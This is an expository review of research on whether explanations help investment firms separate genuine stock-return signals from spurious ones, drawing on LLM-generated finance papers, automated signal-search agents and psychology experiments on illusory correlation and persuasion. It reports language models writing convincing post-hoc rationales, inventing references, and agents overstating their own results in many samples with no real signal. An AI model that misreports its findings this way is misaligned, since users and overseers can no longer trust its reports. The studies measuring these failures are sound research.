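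A reviewer could grade each explanation instead of only checking that it exists. This works if the model writes better explanations for genuine signals than for spurious ones. The closest evidence comes from experiments in hiring and startup investing, reported in a CESifo working paper listed in New Economics Papers' *nep-ain* (2026). Employers and investors screened applicants 4–9% less accurately when the applicants could use ChatGPT, but screening improved for applicants from non-English-speaking countries. In the paper's model, the effect depends on whether the tool improves experts' applications more than other people's. By the same logic, a machine-written explanation could help a reviewer if it clearly expressed a good idea that the analyst would have explained badly.

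### Four theories for one pattern

In *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, published in the Journal of Economic Literature in March, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026) automated the writing of economic explanations. They searched more than 30,000 candidate signals built from company accounts and kept 95 that passed a long series of tests. A language model then wrote four complete papers about each signal, each with a different theory of why the signal predicts returns, for a total of 380 papers.

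The totals differ in an earlier version, the January 2025 working paper *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, in which Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) reported 96 signals with three papers each, or 288 papers. Of 17,074 signals with enough companies and enough history, 7,102 gave significant returns in the simplest test. Only 640 still did after Novy-Marx and Velikov used stricter portfolio rules and gave large companies more weight. Adjusting for six well-known factors left 183, and comparing those with closely related published predictors left 96.

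According to a summary of the project, Novy-Marx and Velikov specified three of the four theories for each signal in advance for the published version. One paper had to argue that investors absorb information slowly, another had to start from companies' production decisions, and a third had to start from the risks to investors' consumption. The model could choose the theory for the fourth. It also named the signals. In the 2025 version, it called current assets divided by a measure of operating earnings "Operating Liquidity Margin". The papers' fictional author, I. M. Harking, is named after HARKing, which means hypothesising after the results are known and presenting the hypothesis as if it had come first. Novy-Marx and Velikov wrote that each paper in the 2025 version took less than a minute to generate.

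All 95 signals had passed strict tests before the model explained them. The study therefore shows that the model can easily produce explanations, not that the signals are spurious. Some of the signals may be flukes, since the tests all drew on past returns, but the explanations don't help identify them. The experiment also included no signals known to be worthless, so it can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. A researcher could measure that rate by having the model explain some ticker-letter strategies as well, then asking reviewers to sort the explanations without knowing which signals were which.

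The experiment undermines rules that favour one kind of explanation. The model attributed signals to slow information, which implies investor error, or to consumption risk, which implies fair compensation, depending on which the prompt requested. A firm that accepts only risk-based explanations could receive one for every signal it tests.

Novy-Marx and Velikov propose judging an explanation partly by its predictions beyond the pattern it was written to explain. For example, if investors are slow to absorb information, the signal might work better among companies that few analysts follow. A spurious signal would pass a 5% test of that prediction about one time in 20. If a correct explanation passed half the time, a pass would favour the correct explanation by a likelihood ratio of 10. The prediction must concern results that the model had no access to, because otherwise the explanation may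 already have been fitted to them.

### Whether readers can tell the difference

Penn State's press release, *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, claims more than the evidence supports. The machine's papers can fairly be called plausible, but calling them indistinguishable would require a blind test in which readers tried to tell them from human papers, and the release describes none. In the 2025 working paper, the two economists noted a "remarkable resemblance" to academic papers but were only considering an evaluation by finance professors. They also found that the model sometimes invented references, which a careful referee could catch.

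The nearest test, a study described by the labour economics research institute IZA, used AI reviewers rather than human ones. They could separate economics papers of different quality but struggled to tell genuine top-tier research from good AI-generated papers. They also favoured well-known authors and prestigious institutions when the content was identical. These weaknesses matter to investment firms that, like Man Numeric, use software for the first round of vetting. *ValueBlindBench* (2026), a proposed method for checking AI judges of investment rationales, warns that such judges reward length and confident phrasing whether or not the reasoning is sound. If one model writes the explanation and a similar model grades it, the grade may mostly reflect style.

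In *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery*, a survey of automated signal research, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn of narrative overfitting, in which a language model finds a plausible explanation for a spurious correlation and makes it look more credible than the data warrant. The explanation fits the same noise as the formula, so a reviewer who treats it as separate evidence counts the same result twice.

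### A mechanism stated before the test

Requiring the explanation first should prevent this. In *Can AI Do Financial Research?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 explain each signal before it was tested. They gave the model 66 items from company accounts and 24 operations, such as ratios, growth rates and industry adjustments. In each of seven rounds, it proposed five signals for each of eight pairs of themes, such as profitability and investment, for a total of 280 proposals. Each contained a formula, a predicted direction and a short explanation. A fixed program tested the formulas on American shares from 1963 to 2024, leaving out the smallest companies, and returned the results to the model for the next round.

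Of these, 159 had a t-statistic beyond 1.96 in the predicted direction. The researchers then tested signals from the same pair of themes against one another, and 38 still added information. Roughly six to nine passed the strictest tests, which included corrections for multiple testing and comparisons with 209 published predictors. In slides on the study, Liu and colleagues reported that only two passed every test.

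All 280 proposals came with a mechanism, so having one could not help a reviewer pick out the survivors. The more than 270 signals that were eliminated were not necessarily all spurious. The step from 159 to 38 removed signals that duplicated others, including any genuine ones, and some later tests were for whether a signal was new as well as whether it was real.

The order of events also gave less protection than it seems to, because the model's prompts included earlier results from the same data. From the second round on, the prompt listed all the previous signals in that pair of themes, with their t-statistics and returns, and instructions to work out what distinguished the strong ones. Even the first-round prompt included the best signals from an earlier computer search. The share of proposals that passed the first test rose from 44% in the first round to 78% in the sixth. The model may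 have been learning about companies or about chance patterns in one historical sample.

In one case, the model predicted that companies earning more profit per dollar of research spending would have higher returns. The data strongly showed the opposite. The model then proposed that the intensity of research spending mattered more, and built a successful signal from that hypothesis. Companies that spend heavily on research often earn little profit per research dollar, so the new signal may partly have been the old one reversed. Man Numeric's ban on flipping a signal would not necessarily prevent this, because the second formula was new and its hypothesis was written before it was tested.

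A simple calculation shows how much one result can give away. For two worthless strategies tested on the same data,

expected second t-statistic = correlation between the strategies × first t-statistic

If the first strategy has a t-statistic of −3, reversing it gives +3. A variant with a correlation of 0.9 to the reversed strategy has an expected t-statistic of 2.7 and about a 95% chance of exceeding 1.96. A worthless signal proposed without knowledge of the first result would have a 2.5% chance. The explanation for the variant was written before the variant was tested, but the first test had already shown which explanation was likely to succeed.

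Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, calling the loop an in-sample search and relying on the later tests. Those tests are much tougher, but they also use data from 1963 to 2024. A correction for 280 trials cannot account for all the published research on the same shares that suggested the themes, and the language model had probably read much of that research. Of the 38 signals that survived the comparison within themes, 17 had already weakened significantly over time.

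### A referee that ignores the story

Yu and colleagues recommend generating hypotheses separately from testing them. Qu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Propose, Don't Judge*, built a system that does this. An agent, meaning a program that chooses its own next steps, may propose any signal from a library, using any reasoning. A fixed statistical procedure, the referee, then admits or rejects each one. The agent cannot alter the referee, which scores each signal only on market data that arrive after the agent submits it, not on explanations or backtests.

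The referee treats evidence as winnings from a bet. Each day, the signal ranks 500 shares, and the referee calculates the correlation between that ranking and the next day's returns. Every signal starts with 1 unit of imaginary capital, which changes by the rule

new capital = old capital × (1 + stake × correlation)

The referee sets the stake before the day's returns are known. With a stake of 0.8, the capital grows by 8% if the correlation is 0.1 and shrinks by 8% if it is −0.1. A good signal's daily correlation averages only 0.02 or 0.03, with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so even a good signal's capital rises and falls for a long time before it becomes large.

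If a signal has no predictive power, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so its capital does not tend to grow. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that the chance of the capital ever reaching 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, even if someone checks every day and stops at the best moment. An ordinary t-test does not have this guarantee, because each extra look is another chance to get a significant result by luck.

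The threshold must be higher when many signals are tested. Qu and colleagues allowed for 2,000 candidates and aimed to keep the expected share of worthless signals among those admitted to at most 5%. The first signal admitted needs capital of 40,000, and the tenth needs 4,000. An agent that resubmits a near-copy of a failed signal gains little, because the copy starts again from 1 and uses up another of the 2,000 places.

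The experiment compared this referee with three looser ones. One ran a t-test every day and admitted a signal the first time it passed. Another gradually lowered the bar for older candidates. The last admitted everything after 126 trading days. The researchers first used a simulated market, in which they knew the truth. The strict referee admitted no false signals there, while the looser ones admitted between 0.26 and 0.85 per submission. They then replayed market data from 2015 to August 2026 for the CSI 500, an index of 500 Chinese companies. These are the average numbers of false admissions in each run of seven to ten years, with four families of signals:

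| Referee | Proposals from a simple script | Proposals from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Strict betting referee | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Daily t-test | 86.2 | 37.4 |
| Bar that falls with age | 105.2 | 43.5 |
| No test | 196.0 | 78.0 |

These counts slightly overstate the strict referee's advantage, because they include returns from the period when it was making its decision. On later returns alone, it made 5 to 11 times fewer false admissions than the looser referees when a script made the proposals, and 2.6 to 4.9 times fewer when a language model did. An admission counted as false if the signal's average correlation was below 0.015, so false admissions include weak signals as well as worthless ones. When the researchers set the threshold for each family at the level needed to cover trading costs, the advantage with the script shrank to two- or threefold.

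Much of the benefit came from waiting for new data, which a firm could do without the betting. Qu and colleagues also simulated a patient trading desk that tested each signal once, after 500 trading days, and corrected for the number of tests. With four families of signals, the desk made 16.4 false admissions, not far above the strict referee's 11.7. With nine families, many of them only slightly predictive, the desk made 41.4, compared with the referee's 9.8.

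The strict referee took a median of about 500 trading days, or two years, to admit a good signal. During that wait, a portfolio that admitted every signal was earning money. Its Sharpe ratio after costs was between 0.59 and 0.77, compared with 0.33 to 0.50 for the strict referee's portfolio. The referee also judged signals by the next day's returns, so it almost never admitted momentum, which in this market was profitable only over a month or more. A more accurate filter can therefore produce a worse portfolio if it is slow or measures the wrong horizon.

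### Agents that judge their own results

Many automated systems let the agent decide whether its own signal works. Chang Liu's *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (November 2026) measured how reliable that decision is. Agents received 700 months of simulated returns and eight unnamed predictors, and could try different models before saying whether their forecast would beat the historical average. In 110 of the samples, none of the predictors had any connection to returns.

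The four agents nevertheless reported success in 16% to 44% of those empty samples, compared with 8% for a conventional regression test corrected for the number of predictors. Liu then added a sentence to three of the agents' instructions, telling them to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after allowing for everything they had tried. The table shows how often each agent reported success. For the two GPT models, the figures without the rule come from new runs. In samples with a true predictor, it explained 1% of the variation in returns.

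| Judge | Empty samples | Samples with a predictor | Empty samples, with rule | Samples with a predictor, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 3% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 59% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 71% | 1% | 15% |
| Regression test | 8% | 56% | n/a | n/a |

Without the rule, a report of success from Claude Opus 5.5 had a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 (74% divided by 34%), compared with 7 for the regression test. Most of this gap comes from the agent's looser threshold for reporting success. When Liu loosened the regression test until its false-positive rate matched each agent's, none of these three agents was clearly better or worse than the test at finding real predictors. The fourth agent, the smaller open model Qwen3-32B, was worse than the test. The simulated markets contained at most one simple relationship, which suits a regression and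 leaves an agent little room to find anything more sophisticated.

Background information also changed the agents' verdicts. In a separate experiment, Liu gave the three commercial agents identical data with an extra sentence stating either that earlier research pointed to a genuine signal or that such signals were very unlikely to work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported success in 61% of samples with the encouraging sentence and 32% with the discouraging one, and GPT-6.1 Terra did so in 87% and 34%. A sensible analyst should give some weight to earlier research, but the encouraging sentence also increased false positives. Some of Terra's models exploited repeated sequences in the simulated data, though a conservative correction for this still left a gap of 42 points between the two conditions.

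### Explanations as a guide to the search

In *Beyond Prompting*, Huang and Fan (2026) built an agent that invents signals for American shares and must give an economic rationale for them. They argue that this requirement, together with the agent's updated record of past results, imposes discipline and limits data mining. A portfolio combining the signals had an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.75 and an annual return of 54.81%. The system also used out-of-sample tests and statistical hurdles, so these results do not isolate the effect of the rationale. The agent's language model may also have already known part of the history. Liu found that one language model, Claude Opus 5.5, could recall some historical factor returns without using tools.

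The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that economic reasoning may improve the choice of signals to test even if an explanation reveals little about a signal that has already passed. If such reasoning doubles the starting share of genuine signals from 5% to 10%, the genuine share of signals that pass a test with a hurdle of 1.96 rises from 46% to 64%. Yu and colleagues similarly want ideas about how markets work to limit what an agent proposes, without letting an idea's appeal affect the test.

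Liu and colleagues offer some support for this. Their model's proposals, which combined two economic themes, passed the first test more often than signals from a computer search within single themes. However, the model had access to the best results of that search before it began, which may explain part of its lead.

The comparison in Qu and colleagues' study is cleaner. With four families of signals and the strict referee in place, 47% of the language model's submissions became useful signals that were still in use at the end of the run, compared with 40% of the script's. Two other language models also beat the script. Without a referee, the language model made far fewer false admissions than the script. Unlike the script, the model had descriptions of each family's economic logic and reports on why earlier signals had failed.

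But an algorithm with no economic knowledge did about as well as the language models under the strict referee. It sent more proposals to the families that had recently succeeded. The language models did better than it before 2020 and worse afterwards. Qu and colleagues suggest that the economic descriptions helped most at the beginning, when the simpler algorithm had no results to learn from.

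## Experiments on how people judge causal explanations

Somebody at the firm has to decide whether to believe the explanation for a signal, whether an analyst or a language model wrote it. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1960s by showing people data with relationships the researchers had chosen, so the researchers knew which answers were wrong.

### Links that were not in the data

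The psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman began with the Draw-a-Person test, in which a clinician looks for signs of a patient's personality in the patient's drawing of a person. In *Test results are what you think they are*, Chapman and Chapman (1982) cite a survey that found it to be one of the two most widely used psychological tests. Many studies had already found the usual signs invalid, but clinicians still believed in them. According to Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *Illusory Correlation*, 91% of the clinicians in the Chapmans' 1967 study said that unusual eyes indicated suspiciousness, and 82% said that a large or emphasised head indicated intelligence.

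The Chapmans then showed students a set of drawings, each with two statements about the person who had supposedly drawn it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. They had assigned the statements at random, so no feature of the drawings went with any symptom. The students still reported the same links as the clinicians. The Chapmans called this illusory correlation, which means seeing a relationship that does not exist, is weaker than it seems, or runs the other way. They found it again in 1969 with the Rorschach inkblot test. King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, note that the illusion was just as strong when students studied the drawings on three consecutive days or looked at each one for as long as they liked.

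The students had no experience with the test, so the clinicians may not have formed their beliefs from experience either. Agreement among experts is therefore less reassuring. King and Koehler cite a review in which handwriting analysts' readings of personality correlated at 0.42 with one another, and untrained people's at 0.30, even though handwriting is nearly useless for judging personality. Members of an investment committee may likewise agree about an explanation because it sounds right to all of them.

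Some training may even make the illusion worse. In a 1976 study that Watts and colleagues describe, Dowling and Graham paired the scales of a personality questionnaire with ten statements about behaviour, so that no statement appeared with one scale more often than another. Undergraduates saw links for six of the ten statements, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw links for nine. The graduate students had taken only one course, so the study shows little about people with years of practice.

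King and Koehler also varied the true relationship, which makes their study more useful for judging a filter. They collected 40 handwritten copies of the same recipe and attached an invented personality profile to each. They then gave other students 15 minutes to study the collection and asked them which features of handwriting went with which traits. The researchers told the students to rely only on the samples and warned them that the features might predict nothing.

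In the first experiment, with 78 students, King and Koehler paired the profiles with the samples at random. In the second, with 58 students, they built in four correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. For each student, two of these ran in the direction that handwriting analysts claim and two in the opposite direction. The table gives the students' average judgements on a scale from −4 to 4, where a positive number means they saw the relationship the analysts claim.

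| Analysts' claim | Data agreed | Random data | Data opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast writers are impulsive | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Large writing shows egotism | 1.9 | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| Expansive writing shows extroversion | 1.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Rising lines show optimism | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The students' average judgement across the four claims was 1.7 when the relationship was nearly perfect and 1.1 when there was none, so their belief in a plausible claim depended only weakly on whether it was true. Most strikingly, students still reported that fast writers were impulsive when nearly all the fast writers were cautious. Speed was one of the hardest features to judge by eye, which may have made it easier for students to see what they expected.

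Much of the effect came from the meanings of the words. A separate group of 80 students, who knew nothing about the handwriting study, rated the similarity in meaning of word pairs such as "fast" and "impulsive". Those ratings explained 47% of the variation in the average judgements in the first experiment, while the small accidental correlations in the data explained almost none. This is a reason to be wary of names like "Operating Liquidity Margin", which Novy-Marx and Velikov's language model gave to one of its ratios. A reviewer may accept the ratio partly because liquidity and margins sound like things that should matter to shareholders.

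A reviewer at an investment firm has a t-statistic, so they do not need to estimate a correlation by leafing through 40 cases. It would be hard to mistake a strong backtest for evidence of the opposite relationship, as the students did with writing speed. The danger comes later, when the reviewer has to decide whether a pattern that really is in the historical data makes sense. Statistics may not prevent errors at that stage, since the clinicians kept trusting signs that published studies had already discredited.

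### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

People can also keep believing an explanation after the evidence for it has been discredited. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave Stanford students short descriptions of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter that included each man's answers to questions about taking risks. Half the students read that the successful firefighter was the bold one, and the other half that he was the cautious one. The researchers later told two-thirds of the students that the cases were fictitious, that other students had received the opposite cases, and that the researchers did not know the true relationship between risk-taking and success.

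The second experiment had 60 students. Half of those who learned that the cases were fictitious had first written an explanation of the pattern. All the students then estimated how much more often superior firefighters would choose the risky option than inferior ones in five new situations. Among students who still trusted the cases, the average estimates differed by 81 percentage points depending on which cases they had read. Among students who knew that the cases were fictitious, the difference was 36 points if they had not written an explanation and 68 points if they had.

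Each group in the second experiment had only ten students, and the effect of writing an explanation was not significant on one of the three measures. Every group that wrote an explanation in that experiment later learned the truth, so writing might have strengthened the belief before the correction instead of protecting it from the correction. The first experiment included students who wrote an explanation without later learning the truth. Their views were no more extreme than those of students in the second experiment who had neither written an explanation nor learned the truth. This suggests that writing protected the belief, although the comparison is between students from different experiments.

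Anderson and colleagues accept that it can be sensible to keep a well-supported belief. A student who realises that firefighting demands a willingness to take risks has a reason for the belief that does not depend on the two cases. But students who read the opposite cases thought of reasons for the opposite conclusion, such as the danger of acting impulsively. One student who had read that taking risks helps told the researchers that their experiment would fail, because nobody could be persuaded of the opposite.

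An investment firm faces the same problem when a developer finds a fault in a backtest after the committee has accepted the explanation for the signal. The committee may still like the signal because the explanation sounds as good as before. The firm would do better to treat the signal as untested and have people who have not read the explanation judge the new backtest.

Requiring analysts to write down a mechanism before a test may also make them more confident in the signal before they see any evidence. Anderson and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which people who explained how something might happen in a person's life came to think it more likely. The rule is still worth having, but someone other than the analyst who wrote the explanation should judge the test.

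### Results that seem obvious afterwards

People who know how an event turned out tend to think that outcome was likely all along. Fischhoff (1975) gave people a passage about a historical or clinical event and four possible outcomes. Some people read only the passage. Others also read a sentence stating which outcome had occurred, but each group was told a different outcome, so three of the four versions were false. Everyone estimated how likely each outcome had been and how relevant each fact in the passage was.

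People who had read that an outcome occurred considered it more likely than people who had not, and were largely unaware that the information had influenced them. Fischhoff argued that this lack of awareness makes it harder to learn from the past. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found that research findings also seem more inevitable to people who already know them. They were responding to the common complaint that a study was unnecessary because anyone could have predicted the result.

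A reviewer who sees the backtest before the explanation is in the same position as Fischhoff's informed groups. Warning the reviewer is unlikely to help much, since Watts and colleagues report that telling people about hindsight bias and asking them to resist it has been largely ineffective. Hiding the result would be safer. A firm could give reviewers only the definition of a ratio and ask whether high values predict high or low returns. If the signals that seem obvious afterwards are also obvious beforehand, reviewers should predict the direction correctly much more than half the time.

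### Why a story fitted to the data is convincing

These errors occur even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, model a case in which someone with an interest in the decision proposes an explanation for data that everyone can see. In their model, the listener adopts whichever available explanation makes the data most likely, given the listener's prior beliefs, and then updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule as if the explanation were true.

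For a signal that is either genuine or worthless, the two steps are

fit = prior × P(data if genuine) + (1 − prior) × P(data if worthless)

new belief = prior × P(data if genuine) ÷ fit

The explanation determines both probabilities of the data. The prior is the listener's initial estimate of the chance that the signal is genuine.

Suppose that a reviewer starts with a prior of 20%, and that the backtest shows five losing years followed by five profitable ones. A worthless signal makes money in half of all years. The simplest story is that a genuine signal makes money in 80% of years throughout. A genuine signal would then produce this exact record with a probability of 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵, or about 0.01%, and a worthless one with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The reviewer should become more sceptical. An analyst who wants the signal approved can tell other stories about the same ten years:

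| Story | Fit | New belief that the signal is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine signal works equally well in every year | 0.08% | 3% |
| A change in regulation five years ago made it start working, and earlier results were random | 0.28% | 72% |
| The change reversed it, so a genuine signal used to lose money in 80% of years | 2.2% | 96% |
| Any signal, genuine or worthless, was bound to have this record | 100% | 20% |

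The second story fits three and a half times as well as the first, so the reviewer in the model adopts it and goes from near-certain rejection to probable acceptance. The third fits better still and makes acceptance even more likely. The last fits perfectly but leaves the reviewer's belief at 20%, because a record that was bound to occur provides no information.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe this as a trade-off between fit and movement in beliefs. Since no probability can exceed 1, the second equation implies that fit is at most the prior divided by the new belief. A story that raises the reviewer's belief from 20% to 80% can therefore have a fit of at most 25%. Such a story can still persuade the reviewer when the honest explanation has a fit of less than 0.1%, because it can fit far better.

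The trade-off is a particular problem for spurious signals. If a backtest was good by luck, the true explanation is that the returns were random, and randomness makes any particular record improbable. Almost any story written to explain that record will fit it better. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that a listener who knows the true explanation can be most misled when that explanation fits poorly. In an earlier version of the paper, they note that a wrong explanation often prevails over the true one for this reason.

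Appointing someone to argue against the signal does not fully solve the problem. In the model, competition pushes persuaders towards stories that fit the data better and so change beliefs less. The reviewer may end up near the original 20%, protected from a misleading story but having learned little from the data.

A better protection is to consider how many other stories the analyst could have told. The change in regulation could have come after any of the first nine years. Suppose that, before seeing the record, the reviewer thought a change was as likely as no change and that all nine dates were equally likely. The story about this particular date then starts out one-ninth as likely as the story with no change, and its better fit to the record raises that to only about 40%. The best of many backtests must clear a higher hurdle for the same reason.

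### Experiments with advisers and competing stories

In *Narrative persuasion*, Barron and Fries tested this kind of persuasion in an experiment about financial advice. An adviser and an investor saw the same historical data for a hypothetical company. The adviser proposed an interpretation, and the investor then judged the company's prospects. The advisers' stories shifted investors' beliefs, and a key factor in how persuasive a story was was how well it fitted the facts. The advisers seem to have expected this, because they systematically tailored their stories to the data.

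The obvious remedy is to tell investors what the adviser stands to gain. *Narrative Persuasion 3*, the registration for a later round of the experiment, includes a version that does so, and another that records the investor's beliefs before the advice. The first version is more relevant to investment firms, where reviewers usually know that the analyst wants the signal approved. But a reviewer who knows that a story is self-serving still has to decide how far to discount it, and can learn little from how well the story fits the data if its author could see the data.

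The economists Sandro Ambuehl and Heidi Thysen gave people conflicting causal interpretations of the same data. *Choosing Between Causal Interpretations* (2024) describes three main types of people: those who followed the interpretation that promised the most attractive outcome, those who chose cautiously, and those who assessed how well each interpretation fit the data. It also identifies features of an interpretation that hid a bad fit. A newer draft puts more emphasis on caution, with many people focusing on the worst outcome that might follow from their choice. The results held when the researchers tripled the stakes.

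Cautious reviewers would approve fewer spurious signals, but they would probably reject more genuine ones too, because caution raises the standard for approval without improving their ability to tell the two apart. A preference for complexity could do more harm. In the 2024 version, more people preferred complex interpretations than preferred simple ones. Among the investment products that Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez studied, the most complex strategies had the largest falls in performance after launch. A reviewer who prefers elaborate mechanisms may therefore favour the signals whose performance is most likely to fall.

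*Causal Narratives* (Charles and Kendall, 2025) studies causal explanations that may be wrong. Participants saw small datasets with three variables: an action, an outcome and an additional variable. Charles and Kendall used neutral terms such as "choice" and "payoff" so that participants would not bring in outside beliefs. In some datasets the additional variable was unrelated to the other two, and in others it was correlated with both.

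An invented example shows how a third variable can support a false story. Suppose that 200 of 400 companies have a high value of some ratio, and that half the shares in each group rise, so the ratio does not predict whether a share rises. Newspapers write about every company with a high ratio and every company whose shares rise, 300 companies in total. An analyst proposes that a high ratio attracts press coverage and that coverage pushes up the share price.

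Both links appear in the data. All the high-ratio companies received coverage, compared with half the others. Shares rose at 200 of the 300 companies with coverage and at none of the companies without it. Someone who combined the two links would expect shares to rise at 67% of high-ratio companies and 33% of the others, but they rose at 50% of each. The mistake is treating coverage as a cause of the rise when it was partly a result of it.

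Charles and Kendall found that causal stories influenced decisions in ways that rational theory cannot explain. Responses varied widely because participants also constructed their own explanations. To study these explanations, the researchers asked participants to look at a dataset and write advice for later participants. They report that many advisers mistook correlation for causation.

A backtest compares the returns of the two groups directly, so it would show that the ratio in this example is useless. A signal that passes its backtest by luck is a greater risk. A reviewer who then checks the proposed mechanism one link at a time could find support for every link and conclude that the data had confirmed the explanation.

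### When a theory improves judgement

However, Wright and Murphy (1984), in *The Utility of Theories in Intuitive Statistics*, found that a prior theory can make people better at judging correlations in noisy data. They pointed out that most earlier studies had compared people's judgements with a conventional statistical standard, not with those of people who had no theory.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the data give an unbiased estimate of a signal's return with a standard error of s, and that a theory gives a guess that is wrong by d. Someone who relies only on the data has an expected squared error of s². For someone who averages the estimate and the guess, it is

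(d² + s²) ÷ 4

Averaging is better whenever the theory's error, d, is less than about 1.7 times the standard error of the data's estimate, s, so a theory is most valuable when data are scarce and s is large. In the stock-market records, a typical predictor's return over five years had a standard error of 45 basis points a month, so a theory could be wrong by as much as 78 basis points and still improve the estimate. With 50 years of equally noisy data, the standard error would fall to about 14 basis points, and the theory could be wrong by only about 25.

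The theory can also be that a signal should earn nothing, which is a very good theory for strategies based on the letters of ticker symbols.

The calculation assumes that the guess did not come from the data. Writing an explanation to match the estimate leaves the estimate as noisy as before. A theory formed before seeing the data can still mislead if it is badly wrong, particularly when the data are clear. The students who thought fast writers were impulsive already had that idea, and they would have done much better by counting.

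None of these experiments had finance professionals judge explanations for signals already known to be genuine or spurious, which would be the most direct test of an investment firm's filter. Researchers could adapt the firefighter study to do this, using signals that have worked for decades but that the reviewers would not recognise. They would show some reviewers the true direction of each signal and others the reverse, with an equally well-written explanation for each. Reviewers who accepted the reversed signals as often as the true ones would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

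## Experiments on telling patterns from noise

People might judge a pattern better when nobody tells them a story about it. Technical analysts, who forecast prices from shapes in past charts, must be able to spot real patterns by eye. Believers in efficient markets reply that the same shapes turn up in random data.

### Real prices against shuffled prices

Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2010), in *Is It Real, or Is It Randomized?*, used an online game to test whether people can tell real price charts from randomized ones. Players watched two moving charts, one real and one a shuffled copy, and clicked on the one they thought was real. They learned immediately whether they were right, then saw the next pair. Seventy-eight people made 8,015 guesses in eight contests, each based on a different asset.

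To make the copy, the researchers shuffled the real price changes and added them up again. For example, a price that goes from 100 to 102, 101 and 104 has changes of +2, −1 and +3. In the order −1, +3, +2, the same changes take the price from 100 to 99, 102 and 104. The changes in the copy have the same average and standard deviation as those in the original, but the copy has none of the patterns that depend on order.

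Players beat chance in all eight contests. The 23 who worked in finance were right 73.6% of the time and the others 72.2%, so professional experience made almost no difference. The asset mattered far more. Players chose correctly 94% of the time with the Russell 2000, an index of small American companies, but only 56% with the exchange rate between the Canadian and US dollars.

Even 56% was better than luck would explain. In that contest, 26 players saw 35 pairs each, and 506 of their 910 guesses were correct. If everyone had guessed at random, the number of correct guesses would have followed a bell curve centred on 455, with a standard deviation of √910 ÷ 2, or about 15. The actual number was 51 higher, or 3.4 standard deviations above the centre. The probability of doing at least that well by luck is 0.0004.

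A later paper, *What do humans perceive in asset returns?* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2014), reports a weaker p-value of 0.0016 for the same guesses. That figure matches a test that treats the 26 players, not the 910 guesses, as the independent observations, which is safer because some players are better than others. In the same paper, the contest based on corn prices narrowly missed significance at the 5% level.

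A small p-value also doesn't mean that the players were good at the task. For the exchange rate, a player choosing a chart raised the odds that it was real from even to only 1.25 to 1. In an earlier study by Keogh and Kasetty, twelve management professors were equally accurate (55.6%) when they sorted six charts into real shares and random series. But they made only 72 judgements in total, too few to rule out luck, so the same accuracy was taken as evidence that people cannot tell the difference.

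### Why judging a backtest is harder

Players seem to have won by learning the texture of each asset's chart. One reported that the real chart was smoother than the copy in two contests and noisier in two others. Markets go through calm and turbulent periods, and shuffling scatters the turbulent days across the whole chart. A viewer can notice this without knowing whether the price will rise next, so spotting the real chart need not help anyone make money.

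In an example from *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) hid the real daily returns of the bank HSBC among seven shuffled copies. They expected readers to struggle to pick out the real series from the 2005 data alone, because that was a calm year. The real series for 1998 to 2005 was much easier to find, because it had bursts of volatility in 1998 and 2001.

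The game also holds constant the average return, which is what a reviewer most needs to judge. Shuffling a trading strategy's monthly returns leaves their average, standard deviation and t-statistic unchanged. The order of the past returns may reveal very little about whether that average will continue or was luck.

Hasanhodzic and colleagues later made the fake charts harder to spot. They generated random returns with the same average, variance and correlation between one return and the next as the real ones. New players recruited online clearly beat chance in five of the eight contests. However, these fake returns came from a bell curve, which produces fewer extreme moves than real markets do, so the players may simply have looked for sudden jumps.

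### Trends in random series

Earlier research was more pessimistic, as Hasanhodzic and colleagues recount. Roberts (1959) argued that charts of random changes look much like charts of share prices. Kroll, Levy and Rapoport (1988) had 40 people choose between two assets with random returns. The researchers told participants this and let them check, but many still kept inventing and discarding theories about trends. De Bondt (1993) found that people tended to see trends in past prices and expect them to continue.

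These results are compatible with those from the game. Players knew that exactly one chart in each pair was real, so they could compare the two. Participants in the 1988 study had no real trend to find and no second chart to show them how random data differs from real data. A false theory about a trend is also hard to unlearn, because in a random series its predictions come true about half the time.

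People may rely on past trends even when they correctly dismiss another signal as useless. In an investment experiment by Andries, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), *Return Predictability, Expectations, and Investment*, participants saw an asset's past returns and a signal that helped predict its next returns in only some rounds. When participants thought the signal was useless, they based their forecasts on past returns instead.

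### False discoveries in a search

Analysts usually look through many charts and report the few that interest them. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, studied how reliable such reports are. They gave 28 students, all of whom had taken at least introductory statistics, a charting tool and data from a fictional shopping website or sleep study. The students had up to 15 minutes to write down observations they thought were reliable. The researchers had generated the data, so they could check whether each observation was true. Over 60% of the students' observations were false.

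*Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (Zgraggen, 2018), a doctoral thesis, gives a fuller account. The students reported 155 observations. In 119 of them they said they had found a pattern, and 91 of those were wrong. In the other 36 they said a pattern was absent, and all but one were right. But absence was usually the right answer. The shopping data had 12 variables, and only six of the 66 possible pairs were truly related.

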